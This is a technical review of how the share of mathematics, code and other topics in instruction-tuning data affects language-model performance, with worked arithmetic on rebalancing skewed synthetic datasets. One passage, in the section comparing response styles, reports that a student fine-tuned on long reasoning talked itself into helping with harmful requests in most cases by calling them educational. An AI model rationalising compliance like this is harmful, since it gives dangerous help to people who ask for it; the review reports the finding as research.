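The mathematics-only student did very badly on MT-Bench, perhaps because it was trained on no conversations. Forgetting is a less obvious explanation, since LLaMA was a base model with little conversational ability to lose. When the training mixture included all the conversations, the damage almost disappeared. Mixing lowered the largest model's score more, from 6.63 to 6.07, so a large amount of mathematics and code can still lower MT-Bench scores.

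Dong and colleagues also varied the proportions. They kept all of ShareGPT and added between 1/256 and all of the mathematics and code, then repeated the experiment with only 1/64 of ShareGPT, about 1,500 conversations. MT-Bench scores changed little in either case as the specialised data grew. They conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio. This fits their finding that general ability appears after about a thousand examples and then improves slowly, while mathematics keeps improving with more data. If so, a dataset can contain a lot of mathematics and still have enough conversations. However, MT-Bench is a small, broad test and could miss losses in a narrower skill.

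Training on the three datasets together improved results when all were small. At full size, each dataset usually produced a better result on its own test when used alone. To see whether overlapping topics caused this conflict, the researchers used InsTag to remove every ShareGPT conversation with a tag containing "code" or "math". This cut the set by about 27%, from 86,000 conversations to 63,000, and weakened the conflict. The researchers suggest that ShareGPT's mathematics and code differ in form from those in the specialised datasets, so the student was learning two ways of handling the same subject.

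Dong and colleagues found clear forgetting when they trained on the datasets one after another. The model trained last on general conversations scored 31.39 on GSM8K, 16 points below the one trained on the mixture, so general data can weaken mathematics too. They reduced this forgetting by training first on all the mathematics and code, then on ShareGPT with 1/256 of the specialised data mixed back in. The resulting model scored 41.92 on GSM8K and 6.08 on MT-Bench.

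### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning generally carried their mathematical gains over to other tasks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often got worse outside mathematics. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with about 47,000 mathematics problems and a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

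For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote worked solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the correct answer. For reinforcement learning, the student wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. Both versions of the student trained only on mathematics.

| Tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
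| Other reasoning, average of four | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning, average of four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

IFEval and HaluEval are two of the four non-reasoning tests. (The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

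Not all of the large losses after supervised fine-tuning are losses of knowledge. HaluEval questions require a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing would score about 50%. The student's score of 2.3% suggests that it seldom answered in the required form. The same caution applies to some gains. Most of the improvement in other reasoning after supervised fine-tuning came from a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6, while the scores for coding and medical questions fell. The base model may have failed many of the planning questions because of their format.

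### Why the two methods transfer differently

In supervised fine-tuning, the student has to imitate every token of a response that another model wrote, including phrases it would rarely have used. Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward of responses that the student itself produces:

E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(y | x)

Here x is the problem, y is a response, r is its reward and π gives the student's probability for each response.

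Huan and colleagues used GRPO, a method that has the student answer each problem several times and compares the answers within that group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. In the usual form of GRPO, each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are correct, every weight is zero and the problem changes nothing. Because the student trains on its own answers, it mostly shifts probability among things it could already write, which leaves its behaviour on other subjects closer to the original.

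The researchers' measurements support this account. On IFEval prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' next-token probabilities was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised fine-tuning on solutions without long reasoning.

In one example, the models had to write a resignation email to a boss, with a title in double angle brackets. The student trained by reinforcement learning ranked 14 tokens differently from the base model, mostly ones that suited the task. The student trained on long solutions ranked 158 differently, including many repetitions of "Wait" and "Alternatively", a stylistic habit carried over from mathematics.

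Measurements of the models' internal representations are less convincing. Huan and colleagues found that these representations shifted less after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on long solutions, and took this as a sign that general abilities were better preserved. But on non-reasoning tasks the average shifts were close, at 36.9 and 38.2, while test scores differed by 32 points.

### The same problems with different responses

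Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to Huan and colleagues' conclusion in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked responses. After one pass through the data, they too found large gains in mathematics, small gains in other reasoning and losses in instruction following. They then continued for eight passes, and scores on coding, science and instruction following recovered and eventually exceeded those of the base model. Responses became very long at first and then shorter, which suggests that the model copied the appearance of long reasoning before it learned to use it.

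They also kept the questions the same and changed the responses:

| Training data | MATH-500 | Coding | IFEval | Conversation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Long reasoning and final solution | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| Final solution only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |

The conversation reward is a reward model's average score for answers to AlpacaEval's questions. Every training set here covers only mathematics and uses the same questions, yet IFEval scores range from 52.8% to 71.7%. The human-written solutions were often short and sometimes missed steps. Training on them made the student worse even at mathematics, so the topic can't explain its poor results elsewhere.

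Not every model recovered. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model, scored lower on IFEval after training on long reasoning, at 46.9% compared with 51.1%. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little or got worse on every test. Long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 67.3% of responses to such requests, the 14-billion-parameter student reasoned its way into helping, for example by calling the answer educational. The figure was 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone and 6.3% for the base model.

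Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Typhoon T1*, give another comparison in which the topic shares stay fixed. They took 55,677 examples on mathematics, coding, instruction following, safety and finance, and used other models to rewrite the responses as long, structured reasoning. They then trained a three-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions and initially scored 57.3% on GSM8K and 69.3% on IFEval. Training on the original responses reduced these scores to 20.6% and 17.7%, while training on the rewritten ones gave 62.0% and 53.6%. The rewriting may have improved the responses' quality as well as their form, but a count of topics would not distinguish the two datasets.

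A student model that is already aligned has more abilities to lose in fine-tuning than a base model does. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for particular tasks reduced general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points, with losses in instruction following and in understanding other languages. The starting model matters when comparing studies, because Ren and colleagues deliberately used base models to measure new abilities instead of the loss of old ones. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) treats poor transfer as a possible result of unfavourable training conditions, not an inherent limit of supervised fine-tuning.

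### Does mathematics teach general reasoning?

The argument for more mathematics is that it requires a student model to break a problem into steps, check them and go back after a mistake, and that this procedure helps elsewhere. Ren and colleagues' best evidence comes from Countdown, a game that involves combining given numbers to reach a target and requires almost no knowledge beyond basic arithmetic. After training on 20,000 Countdown games with long reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter student improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 43.8% on coding, but its IFEval score fell by about three points. The procedure evidently transferred, but the student still needed to have learned the science already, and the weaker InternLM model gained much less in mathematics.

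In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a small reasoning model's mathematics score from 40.2 to 48.1 and its question-answering score from 38.9 to 47.3. Later training on question answering slightly reduced the mathematics score, and a short return to mathematics restored it.

*Beyond IID* tests how subjects affect one another in ordinary instruction data. The researchers built a base dataset with 1,000 instructions in each of 29 categories, then added 2,000 instructions from one category at a time and fine-tuned Qwen-1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured the probability that each student gave to reference answers in every category. The effect of category i on category j is the average of

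(gain on j from adding i) / (gain on j from adding j)

If adding mathematics raised the science score by 0.02 and adding science raised it by 0.05, the ratio would be 0.4, so one mathematics instruction would be worth 0.4 of a science instruction for learning science. A negative ratio means that adding one category made the student model worse at the other.

The researchers found many effects, both positive and negative. Programming instructions helped with mathematics and code but hurt science knowledge and open-ended questions. The categories fell into two groups, symbolic reasoning (including mathematics and code) and knowledge and common sense. The number of examples in the other categories never changed, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the negative effects. A change in style could explain them, since a fine-tuned model that phrases its answers differently will assign a lower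 probability to the reference answers even if its own are correct.

When the researchers removed one category at a time, students trained without mathematics or code did significantly worse in other categories, but they did not need those categories to learn mathematics or code. This is the strongest evidence for including some mathematics in a general dataset, but it is not evidence for letting mathematics dominate. In a separate test, spreading extra mathematics and code instructions evenly through training did not reliably help, while concentrating them in the first pass and reducing them in the last generally did.

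The order of training also matters in reinforcement learning. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that mathematics training helped a model learn science when it came before the science training, but reduced science accuracy when it came after. A dataset's topic shares are the same in either order, so one cannot predict the effect from them.

*Beyond IID* also directly tests changing the proportions, comparing 50,000 instructions chosen using the measured effects with 50,000 chosen for quality and complexity. Llama-3-8B scored 7.51 on MT-Bench with the first set and 7.13 with the second, and Qwen scored 7.17 and 7.02. The first set gave more weight to mathematical modelling and Python, but also to summarising and academic writing, which other categories could not easily replace.

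The published formula for choosing that mix maximises a weighted sum of the category shares, requiring only that the shares are positive and add up to 1. The best solution would put nearly everything into one category, so the formula can't be the whole method, and the researchers presumably set further limits.

### Mixtures tested in 2026

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report by a team at the Chinese technology company ZTE, comes closer to comparing a mathematics-heavy dataset with a mixed one. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 100,000 mathematics examples, on 150,000 general examples without dedicated mathematics or code, and on a mixture of 150,000 examples. The mixture contained 44,000 mathematics examples (29%), 17,000 code examples and 89,000 general ones.

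| Test | Mathematics only | General only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 42.5 | 31.7 | 44.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.3 | 63.9 | 61.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.4 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| IFEval | 76.5 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 56.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 |

The mixture contained less than half as much mathematics but produced about the same mathematics scores. Its lead on AIME was half a question out of 30, too small to show that it was better. General text did as well as mathematics on MATH-500, though not on the harder competition problems. The MATH-500 result suggests that long, logical responses on other subjects can teach some of the same skills. The general set's large lead on ZebraLogic may exaggerate this transfer, because the team warns that some of the set's examples may resemble the test puzzles.

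The weak instruction following seems to be due more to a lack of examples written for that skill than to the presence of mathematics. The mathematics-only student scored six points below Qwen's official version of the model, which scored 82.6 on IFEval, but the general-only student did slightly worse still. Adding examples written for instruction following to a mixture brought the score back up to 82.3. The six-point gap does not measure forgetting, because the official model was trained separately and was not the starting point of these experiments.

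The quality of the responses again affected scores as much as the mixture did. In another run, the team removed the 7.1% of examples whose answers failed a check, and the score on the 2025 AIME problems rose by 7.1 points and the IFEval score by 2.2. The team had also used its test results to set the mixture's proportions, which probably favoured the mixture in the final comparison.

*DataFlex-RL* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled test, though for reinforcement learning and only three reasoning subjects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on equal amounts of mathematics, logic and science, or let one of three methods adjust the proportions during training. Across 12 random seeds, the adjusted mixtures scored on average between 0.16 and 0.61 points higher than the equal mix, which scored 49.0, but the margins of error for all three differences included zero. The methods did change the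 training mix, so moderate changes in the share of mathematics seem to matter little among subjects this closely related.

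## Ways to correct a skewed dataset

A developer can correct a skewed dataset by removing instructions, adding new ones or changing how often each one appears in training. It helps to first calculate how many instructions to remove or add, because a seemingly modest change in one topic's share can require discarding most of the dataset or more than tripling its size.

### Cutting or adding

Suppose 70,000 of 100,000 instructions are mathematics and the target is 20%. If the developer only removes mathematics instructions, the 30,000 others have to make up 80% of the dataset. That leaves 37,500 instructions, of which 7,500 are mathematics. If the developer instead keeps all the mathematics, the dataset has to grow to 350,000 instructions, which means adding 250,000 on other topics.

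| Approach | Mathematics | Other topics | Total | New instructions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only | 7,500 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 0 |
| Keep the original size | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Keep all the mathematics | 70,000 | 280,000 | 350,000 | 250,000 |

In general, a dataset that keeps M instructions on a topic and already has O others needs

M(1 − t) / t − O

new instructions on other topics to bring the first topic's share down to t.

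The generator that caused the skew could supply more instructions on other subjects, but inefficiently. If 70% of its output is still mathematics, it has to write roughly 833,000 instructions to produce 250,000 on other subjects. This is practical with Magpie. At the speed of the original eight-billion-parameter run, writing them would take less than half an hour on four graphics processors, and the developer could discard the mathematics before the much slower step of generating responses. The other subjects would keep the proportions the generator gives them, so a subject it almost never writes about would still be almost absent unless the developer steered the generator toward it.

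### System prompts that name a domain

A developer can steer Magpie toward a field by naming it in a system prompt placed before the marker that opens the user's turn. Xu and colleagues did this for their reasoning booster, and they offer similar prompts for code, translation and particular languages. They also steered the topics by generating instructions with specialist models such as Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

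Distilabel, a software library that implements the method of Xu and colleagues, accepts a set of system prompts with a probability for each. If prompt k has probability wₖ, and a fraction pₖᵢ of its output is on topic i, the expected share of topic i is

Σₖ wₖpₖᵢ

Suppose 70% of a generator's instructions are about mathematics when it has no system prompt, and 2% are when the prompt names another subject. For a dataset that is 20% mathematics, the developer can take about 26% of the instructions from the generator without a system prompt and must take the other 74% from prompts that name other subjects. The developer then has to choose the subjects for that 74% by hand, and any subject missing from those prompts will be scarce.

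Distilabel draws a system prompt for each batch rather than each instruction, so the topic mix of a small run can differ from the intended one by chance. With 100 batches and a 20% probability for the mathematics prompt, the actual share of mathematics batches would typically be off by about four percentage points.

A steered generator can also stay on topic without writing a usable instruction. In one of Distilabel's examples, the system prompt describes an assistant that helps secondary-school students with calculus. The user turn generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct begins with "That's me!" and includes the question "What kind of calculation are you most effective at?" A tagger would probably count this as mathematics, but it contains no problem to solve.

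System prompts may also affect difficulty. When Xu and colleagues added a general system prompt that named no subject, the instructions became easier and somewhat worse, and they recommend leaving it out by default. If prompts that name a domain have the same effect, instructions on the topics a developer adds will be easier than those the generator wrote without a system prompt.

### Starting from a list of disciplines

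A topic list gives tighter control, because every instruction starts from an entry on it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, modelled theirs on the education system and called the method GLAN. GPT-4 proposed a hierarchy of academic and vocational fields, and people voted on which entries to keep. This left 126 disciplines. The remaining steps were automatic:

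1. GPT-4 listed the subjects a student of each discipline should learn, on average 100 to 200.
2. It wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts in each.
3. A program drew one or two sessions at random, and up to five of their concepts.
4. GPT-4 wrote a homework question on those concepts, and GPT-3.5 answered it.

The random draws provide much of the variety. A session with five concepts allows 31 selections, and two such sessions allow 575 selections that include concepts from both. The researchers generated ten million instruction-response pairs and fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B on them.

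| Test | Mistral-7B | After GLAN |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 43.4 | 80.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.0 | 48.8 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 52.0 | 60.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 70.1 | 68.6 |

The list covered the humanities and social sciences, but scores in those subjects fell slightly, so including a subject in the dataset did not guarantee improvement in it. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's step-by-step reasoning helps with scientific problems but can introduce errors in questions that mostly require recall. The test procedure might also explain small losses, because the fine-tuned model wrote out its answers, while researchers usually score base models by the probability they assign to each option.

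Sampling every discipline equally gives larger shares to the broader fields that contain more disciplines. Li and colleagues built a test set with 50 questions from each of the 126 disciplines. Applied science made up 42.1% of the set, the humanities 15.9%, and formal science, which presumably includes mathematics, 3.2%. The real share of mathematics is probably higher than 3.2%, because subjects can appear under several disciplines. Calculus, for example, belongs to both mathematics and physics, and the researchers kept these repeats because they may reflect a subject's importance.

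The list also favours questions a teacher might set. People ask chatbots to shorten emails and plan birthday parties, and a curriculum has no obvious place for either. A developer who wanted GLAN's output to match a user log would need to add entries for everyday tasks and decide how many questions each entry should receive.

### Personas

Another way to vary the subjects is to vary who is asking. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes Persona Hub, a collection of a billion short descriptions of people gathered automatically from web data. A generator then writes what each person might ask, on the reasoning that a nurse and a bus driver need help with different things.

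How much personas affect topic shares depends on the rest of the prompt. Tulu 3 used personas when having GPT-4o write new prompts to fill gaps, but the subjects were already chosen, so a persona could only change the setting of a problem. If the prompt leaves the subject open, the topic mix depends on the kinds of people web pages describe, and there is no reason to expect them to match the people who use chatbots.

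Instructions generated with personas have been less varied than human-written ones, at least in wording. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two persona-based sets with two human-written ones. They measured how much the text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more, and how many of its word sequences were distinct.

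| Instructions | Written by | Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | Distinct sequences (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Robots | People | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| Dolly | People | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Persona Hub | Model with personas | 2.84 | 2.00 |
| Tulu 3, persona-based part | Model with personas | 3.20 | 1.51 |

The synthetic sets were also worse on the three other measures. All five measures mainly reflect wording, so a dataset that covered 50 subjects with one sentence pattern could score badly. Still, the comparison suggests that the generator's habits persist when its persona changes.

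Kambhatla and colleagues then tested whether detailed personas help more than simple ones. They took 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas, and shortened each persona to its first clause, so "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy" became "a PR manager". DeepSeek-V3's responses scored 3.15 on a measure of distinct sequences with no persona, 3.23 with short personas and 3.26 with detailed ones. Asking for shorter responses, with no persona, raised the score to 3.32. Personas made almost no difference to this measure for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

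These were responses to fixed prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about how personas affect the choice of subject. Having a base model write the first drafts, as in BARE, also widens a generator's range of subjects, but it doesn't let the developer control each subject's share of the dataset.

### A user and a motive from a web page

SynthQuestions, the million-instruction dataset described in *From Real to Synthetic*, takes its subjects from documents. Given a web page, a model generates a plausible reader and a reason that reader would want help, then writes the reader's request. In one example, the page is about genetic tests on thyroid samples, and the reader is a medical researcher who is frustrated by the limits of current tests and asks how to design a better one.

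To show the model what a realistic request looks like, the researchers first collected 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets. They treated all seven as human-labelled, although UltraChat is synthetic. They grouped instructions with similar embeddings and kept one per group, which left 690,000. A Llama model scored these on seven qualities taken from Arena-Hard, such as specificity and technical accuracy, and 29,000 got full marks. For each of those, the researchers found a related web page with Google and had the model invent a user and a motive that connected the page to the request.

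A small Llama model used these as examples to write new requests from other pages. The researchers discarded anything that scored below 3 out of 7, sorted the rest into topics with BERTopic and kept the highest-scoring instructions in each topic.

Selecting within topics stops one high-scoring subject from filling the whole dataset. How much it balances the dataset depends on the number of examples kept per topic, which the paper does not state. Keeping the same fraction of every topic would leave the shares unchanged. Keeping the same number would give BERTopic's clusters equal shares, but if 40 of 100 clusters were branches of mathematics, mathematics would still make up 40% of the dataset. The earlier cut-off could also shift the mix, because technical accuracy is easier to show in a programming question than in a request for a bedtime story.

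Most of the pages came from FineWeb, a general web collection, but the researchers deliberately added documents on mathematics and coding. They tested the effect of this with sets of 100,000 instructions:

| Training set | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SynthQuestions sample | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| Without the added mathematics and code documents | 15.50 | 50.34 |
| Without documents, users or motives | 10.64 to 10.85 | 43.77 to 45.26 |

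The added documents raised the arithmetic score by eight points but did not noticeably change the AlpacaEval score, as one might expect, since only about 3% of that test is mathematics. This is one of the cleaner results on correcting a shortage, because the size of the dataset and the method of writing instructions stayed the same. Starting from documents at all had a larger benefit, as can be seen by comparison with the last row, where a 70-billion-parameter model wrote new instructions directly from examples of good ones, without documents.

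Llama-3-8B trained on the full million SynthQuestions examples scored 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled measure, 15.4% on Arena-Hard and 70.5% on GSM8K. The paper's main comparison shows SynthQuestions ahead of three other public datasets on AlpacaEval, but leaves out Magpie. The same base model did better on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when trained on Magpie-Pro's 300,000 filtered pairs. SynthQuestions seems to have the advantage in arithmetic, where Magpie is weak, but not in general conversation.

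Correcting one shortage can leave others. Qwen2.5-7B trained on 100,000 SynthQuestions pairs scored 28.1% on GPQA, a test of expert-level science, compared with 33.3% when trained on the synthetic dataset GenQA. The researchers take this as a sign that biology, physics and chemistry need more attention. Their point is sensible, although GPQA has so few questions that chance could explain much of the five-point gap. They acknowledge that they did not study which mix of source documents works best.

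### Caps, weights and mislabelled instructions

The simplest way to correct an existing dataset is to cap the number of instructions per topic. The right cap depends on whether it applies to every topic. Take the invented dataset of 12 topics again, with 100,000 instructions: 70% mathematics, 15% coding and 1.5% for each of ten others. Capping only mathematics at 7,500 instructions brings it to the 20% target. If the same cap applies to every topic, coding also falls to 7,500, the total shrinks to 30,000 and mathematics makes up 25%. A general cap has to be 5,000 to reach 20%, which leaves only 25,000 instructions. InsTag's selection algorithm, by contrast, includes every tag but places no limit on any subject, so one subject can still dominate.

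With weighting, the developer keeps all 70,000 mathematics examples but gives each a 10.7% chance of use in any pass through the data, so an average pass includes 7,500 of them. If the program draws a new sample for each pass, the student trains on about 20,000 different mathematics problems in three passes, compared with 7,500 if the developer cuts the mathematics examples to that number. The developer can instead use every mathematics example once per pass and repeat the other 30,000 examples about nine times. That keeps more training on mathematics but risks making the student memorise the repeated examples.

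Both caps and weights depend on the labels, so modest tagging errors can leave a dataset skewed. Suppose a tagger recognises 90% of the mathematics and wrongly labels 3% of everything else as mathematics. In the dataset with 70,000 mathematics instructions, it labels 63,900 instructions as mathematics and 36,100 as other topics. To reduce the apparent share of mathematics to 20%, the developer keeps only 9,025 of the instructions labelled as mathematics. But the instructions labelled as other topics include 7,000 mathematics instructions that the tagger missed, so the true share is about 35%.

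The problem arises because cutting a topic removes instructions that were correctly labelled with it but leaves those that the labelling missed. It is worst when one topic is very dominant, which is when a developer most wants to cut. Manually checking a few hundred instructions labelled "other" would reveal the problem.

### Infinity Instruct's rare seeds

A developer can also use tags to decide which instructions to expand. The makers of Infinity Instruct Subject started with their tagged pool of about seven million examples. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* gives four criteria for choosing seeds:

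- **Rare tags:** every instruction with a tag that occurs fewer than 200 times, and a random 30% of those with a tag that occurs 200 to 500 times.
- **Many skills:** instructions with more than four tags.
- **Poorly learned:** 200,000 instructions from among those on which the base model's loss was unusually high.
- **Hard to follow:** the 50,000 instructions whose loss fell least after fine-tuning.

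Together these gave about 1.2 million seeds. A stronger model rewrote them in the style of Evol-Instruct and checked the results. The researchers then compared the answers of a model trained on the data with reference answers to find its weaknesses. They had the stronger model identify the missing skill or knowledge and generated new questions to teach that skill or knowledge. The finished dataset has 1.47 million instructions.

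Only the first criterion directly favours neglected subjects. The others select for difficulty or complexity, and could easily favour mathematics. Even the first works on tags rather than subjects. Suppose a pool has 9,000 instructions on mathematics, divided among 60 narrow tags that occur 150 times each, and 9,000 on cooking, all tagged "recipes". The rule would take all of the mathematics and none of the cooking, although the two subjects are equally common. A tagger that divides mathematics finely therefore makes it look neglected. The tagging system's cut-off of 100 uses also means that a subject too rare to have a surviving tag cannot count as rare.

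After fine-tuning on the dataset, Qwen2-7B outperformed Qwen's official version, scoring 28.1 against 20.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.7 against 19.6 on Arena-Hard. The stronger generator, the rewriting and the targeted questions could all have contributed, so these scores do not show how much the rare seeds helped.

### Combining Tulu 3 and SmolTalk

Merging two datasets with different strengths can correct the skew in both, provided the selection of examples does not introduce a new one. Djuhera and colleagues tried this with the two datasets they had labelled, Tulu 3 (940,000 examples) and SmolTalk (1.04 million). Tulu 3 has the larger share of mathematics, while SmolTalk has more writing and advice.

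They first took samples of about 100,000 examples each from Tulu 3 and SmolTalk and filtered them using Magpie's labels. They kept conversations of several turns only if the request was rated "excellent" and the response scored 5 out of 5. They kept single exchanges only if the request was rated "excellent" and the response scored above the median. This left 80,000 examples. Although the rule did not use topic labels, it reduced the share of information seeking to 12%, compared with 25% in Tulu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. The student model trained on the filtered data did worse on coding and instruction following than with either original sample.

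The researchers therefore relaxed the thresholds for underrepresented categories and let in requests rated "good". That added 3,000 examples. Even if all 3,000 had been information seeking, its share would have risen only to about 15%, so the repair was small. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training set | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 sample, 100,000 | 65.88 | 50.61 | 66.03 | 48.07 |
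| SmolTalk sample, 100,000 | 67.70 | 52.44 | 65.66 | 48.88 |
| Quality rule only, 80,000 | 66.64 | 48.76 | 64.38 | 48.33 |
| With categories restored, 83,000 | 69.45 | 51.22 | 63.94 | 48.55 |

The evidence for this approach is mixed, although Djuhera and colleagues regard the result as confirmation. The gain on HumanEval is four problems out of 164. The extra examples were meant to restore instruction following, which rose by 3.3 points for the smaller SmolLM2 but fell slightly for this model.

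Applying the second rule to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tulu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.62 when trained on TuluTalk, 51.38 on SmolTalk and 50.32 on Tulu 3. TuluTalk also had the highest average for the four other base models tested, so its small lead is less likely to be due to chance. Tulu 3 was still better for coding, scoring 58.54 on HumanEval compared with 56.49 for TuluTalk.

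TuluTalk is good evidence that a developer can drop the weaker examples from two large datasets without losing performance. It is weaker evidence about balance, because the selection rule changed quality, the number of turns and topic shares together. A comparison with 808,000 randomly selected examples with the same topic shares would have helped to separate these effects. The researchers conclude that the best ratios depend on the task.

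### Selecting for coverage of a target

Some recent selection methods need no topic labels. They use a small sample of the task the student should learn and look for synthetic examples that supply what the existing data lack. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, represent each instruction as a list of numbers φ taken from inside the model. A matrix A sums up the training data so far, and a matrix Q does the same for the target sample. The coverage gained by adding an instruction is

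φᵀA⁻¹QA⁻¹φ / (1 + φᵀA⁻¹φ)

This is large when the instruction resembles the target sample and differs from the existing training data. The formula is easier to understand in an idealised case where φ records only the instruction's topic. If the training data have nᵢ examples on topic i, and the topic's share of the target is qᵢ, the gain is

qᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ + 1))

If a dataset has 90 mathematics examples and 10 writing examples, and the target is an equal split, a new writing example is worth about 74 times as much as a new mathematics example. Each added writing example makes the next one less valuable, so the selection moves toward an equal split without further adjustment.

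In this idealised case, however, repeatedly choosing the example with the largest gain makes each nᵢ proportional to the square root of qᵢ, so the selected data does not settle at the target shares. If the target were 80% writing and 20% mathematics, the selected data would approach 67% and 33%. The method gives small topics more than their target share because the first examples on a topic produce the largest gains.

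Coverage does not take the response into account, and the response may be wrong. Ba and colleagues therefore also estimate how much one training step on each candidate would reduce the model's loss on the target sample. Their algorithm ranks the candidates by this estimate. It makes its first choice from the top two candidates, its second from the top four, and so on, each time taking the unselected candidate with the largest coverage gain.

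The experiment started with a small Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned on 2,048 GSM8K problems. Another 512 problems served as the target sample, and the method selected from 4,096 synthetic solutions, 65% of them verified as correct. With 128 solutions selected, the student answered 87.34% of 1,024 held-out problems correctly, compared with 85.19% when the selection used coverage alone. The best competing method, OptimSyn, which estimates each example's influence on the target task, reached 86.07%, or about 13 fewer correct answers. With 512 solutions selected, the two methods were level. All the data were mathematics, so the experiment tested selection within one subject, and nobody has shown that the method corrects an imbalance between subjects.

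The theory behind the method bears more directly on filling gaps. In a simplified linear model, more synthetic data on an underrepresented topic helps only up to a point if the responses are systematically wrong. The best amount, relative to the information in the real data, is

μ* = (σ² − τ²) / (2η² − σ² − τ²)

when both the numerator and the denominator are positive. Here σ² is the random noise in real responses, τ² is the extra noise in synthetic ones, and η measures the systematic error, scaled up when there are more real data to compare it with. If σ² is 1, τ² is 0.5 and η² is 1, the best amount equals the information in the real data. If η² is 2, it is a fifth of that.

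Ba and colleagues also prove that if the real data contain nothing on a topic, it is impossible to tell from synthetic responses alone whether they are systematically wrong. A developer who adds 50,000 legal questions to a dataset that had none therefore needs some trustworthy legal answers to check the synthetic ones against.

Several other methods in the comparison would treat topics differently. G-Vendi applies the Vendi score to a model's training gradients and, like that score, can reward variety within one dominant subject. Covariance matching selects data to be statistically similar to the target sample and should come closer to the target's topic shares. LESS favours examples whose effect on the model resembles that of the target examples, but it scores each one separately, so it could choose many that teach the same thing.

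### Choosing the target

All these corrections need a target that suits the student's intended use. Using the GSM8K sample from Ba and colleagues as the target, for example, would push a general dataset towards arithmetic. For a general assistant, Ma and colleagues' results suggest training on the human-written instructions in a user log, where licences and privacy allow, instead of only matching a generated dataset to the log.

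Giving every topic an equal share requires no data about users, but the result depends on how the developer divides the topics, as with GLAN's 126 disciplines. It can also waste effort, since 50 instructions on medieval heraldry would get as large a share of the dataset as everything people ask about their health. In the experiments on meeting summaries and scientific translation, equalising shares helped the smallest domains and usually harmed the largest.

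Matching users' requests exactly may not be best either, because some topics take more examples to learn. Suppose the student's score on topic i rises by aᵢ points each time its number of examples doubles, and the topic makes up a share wᵢ of what users want. If topics do not affect one another, the best dataset gives each topic a share proportional to wᵢaᵢ. For example, if users ask for writing ten times as often as mathematics, but doubling the examples adds four points in mathematics and only one in writing, the best share for mathematics is 4/14, or 29%. This is about three times its 9% share of requests, but well below the 50% it would get in an equal split.

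The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Dong and colleagues' finding that mathematics keeps improving with more data while gains in general ability soon slow down. So there can be a good reason to skew a dataset relative to its users. Estimating aᵢ takes a few small training runs with different amounts of each topic and a separate test for each topic. Topics affect one another, as *Beyond IID* found for programming and science, so the formula only gives a starting mix to test.
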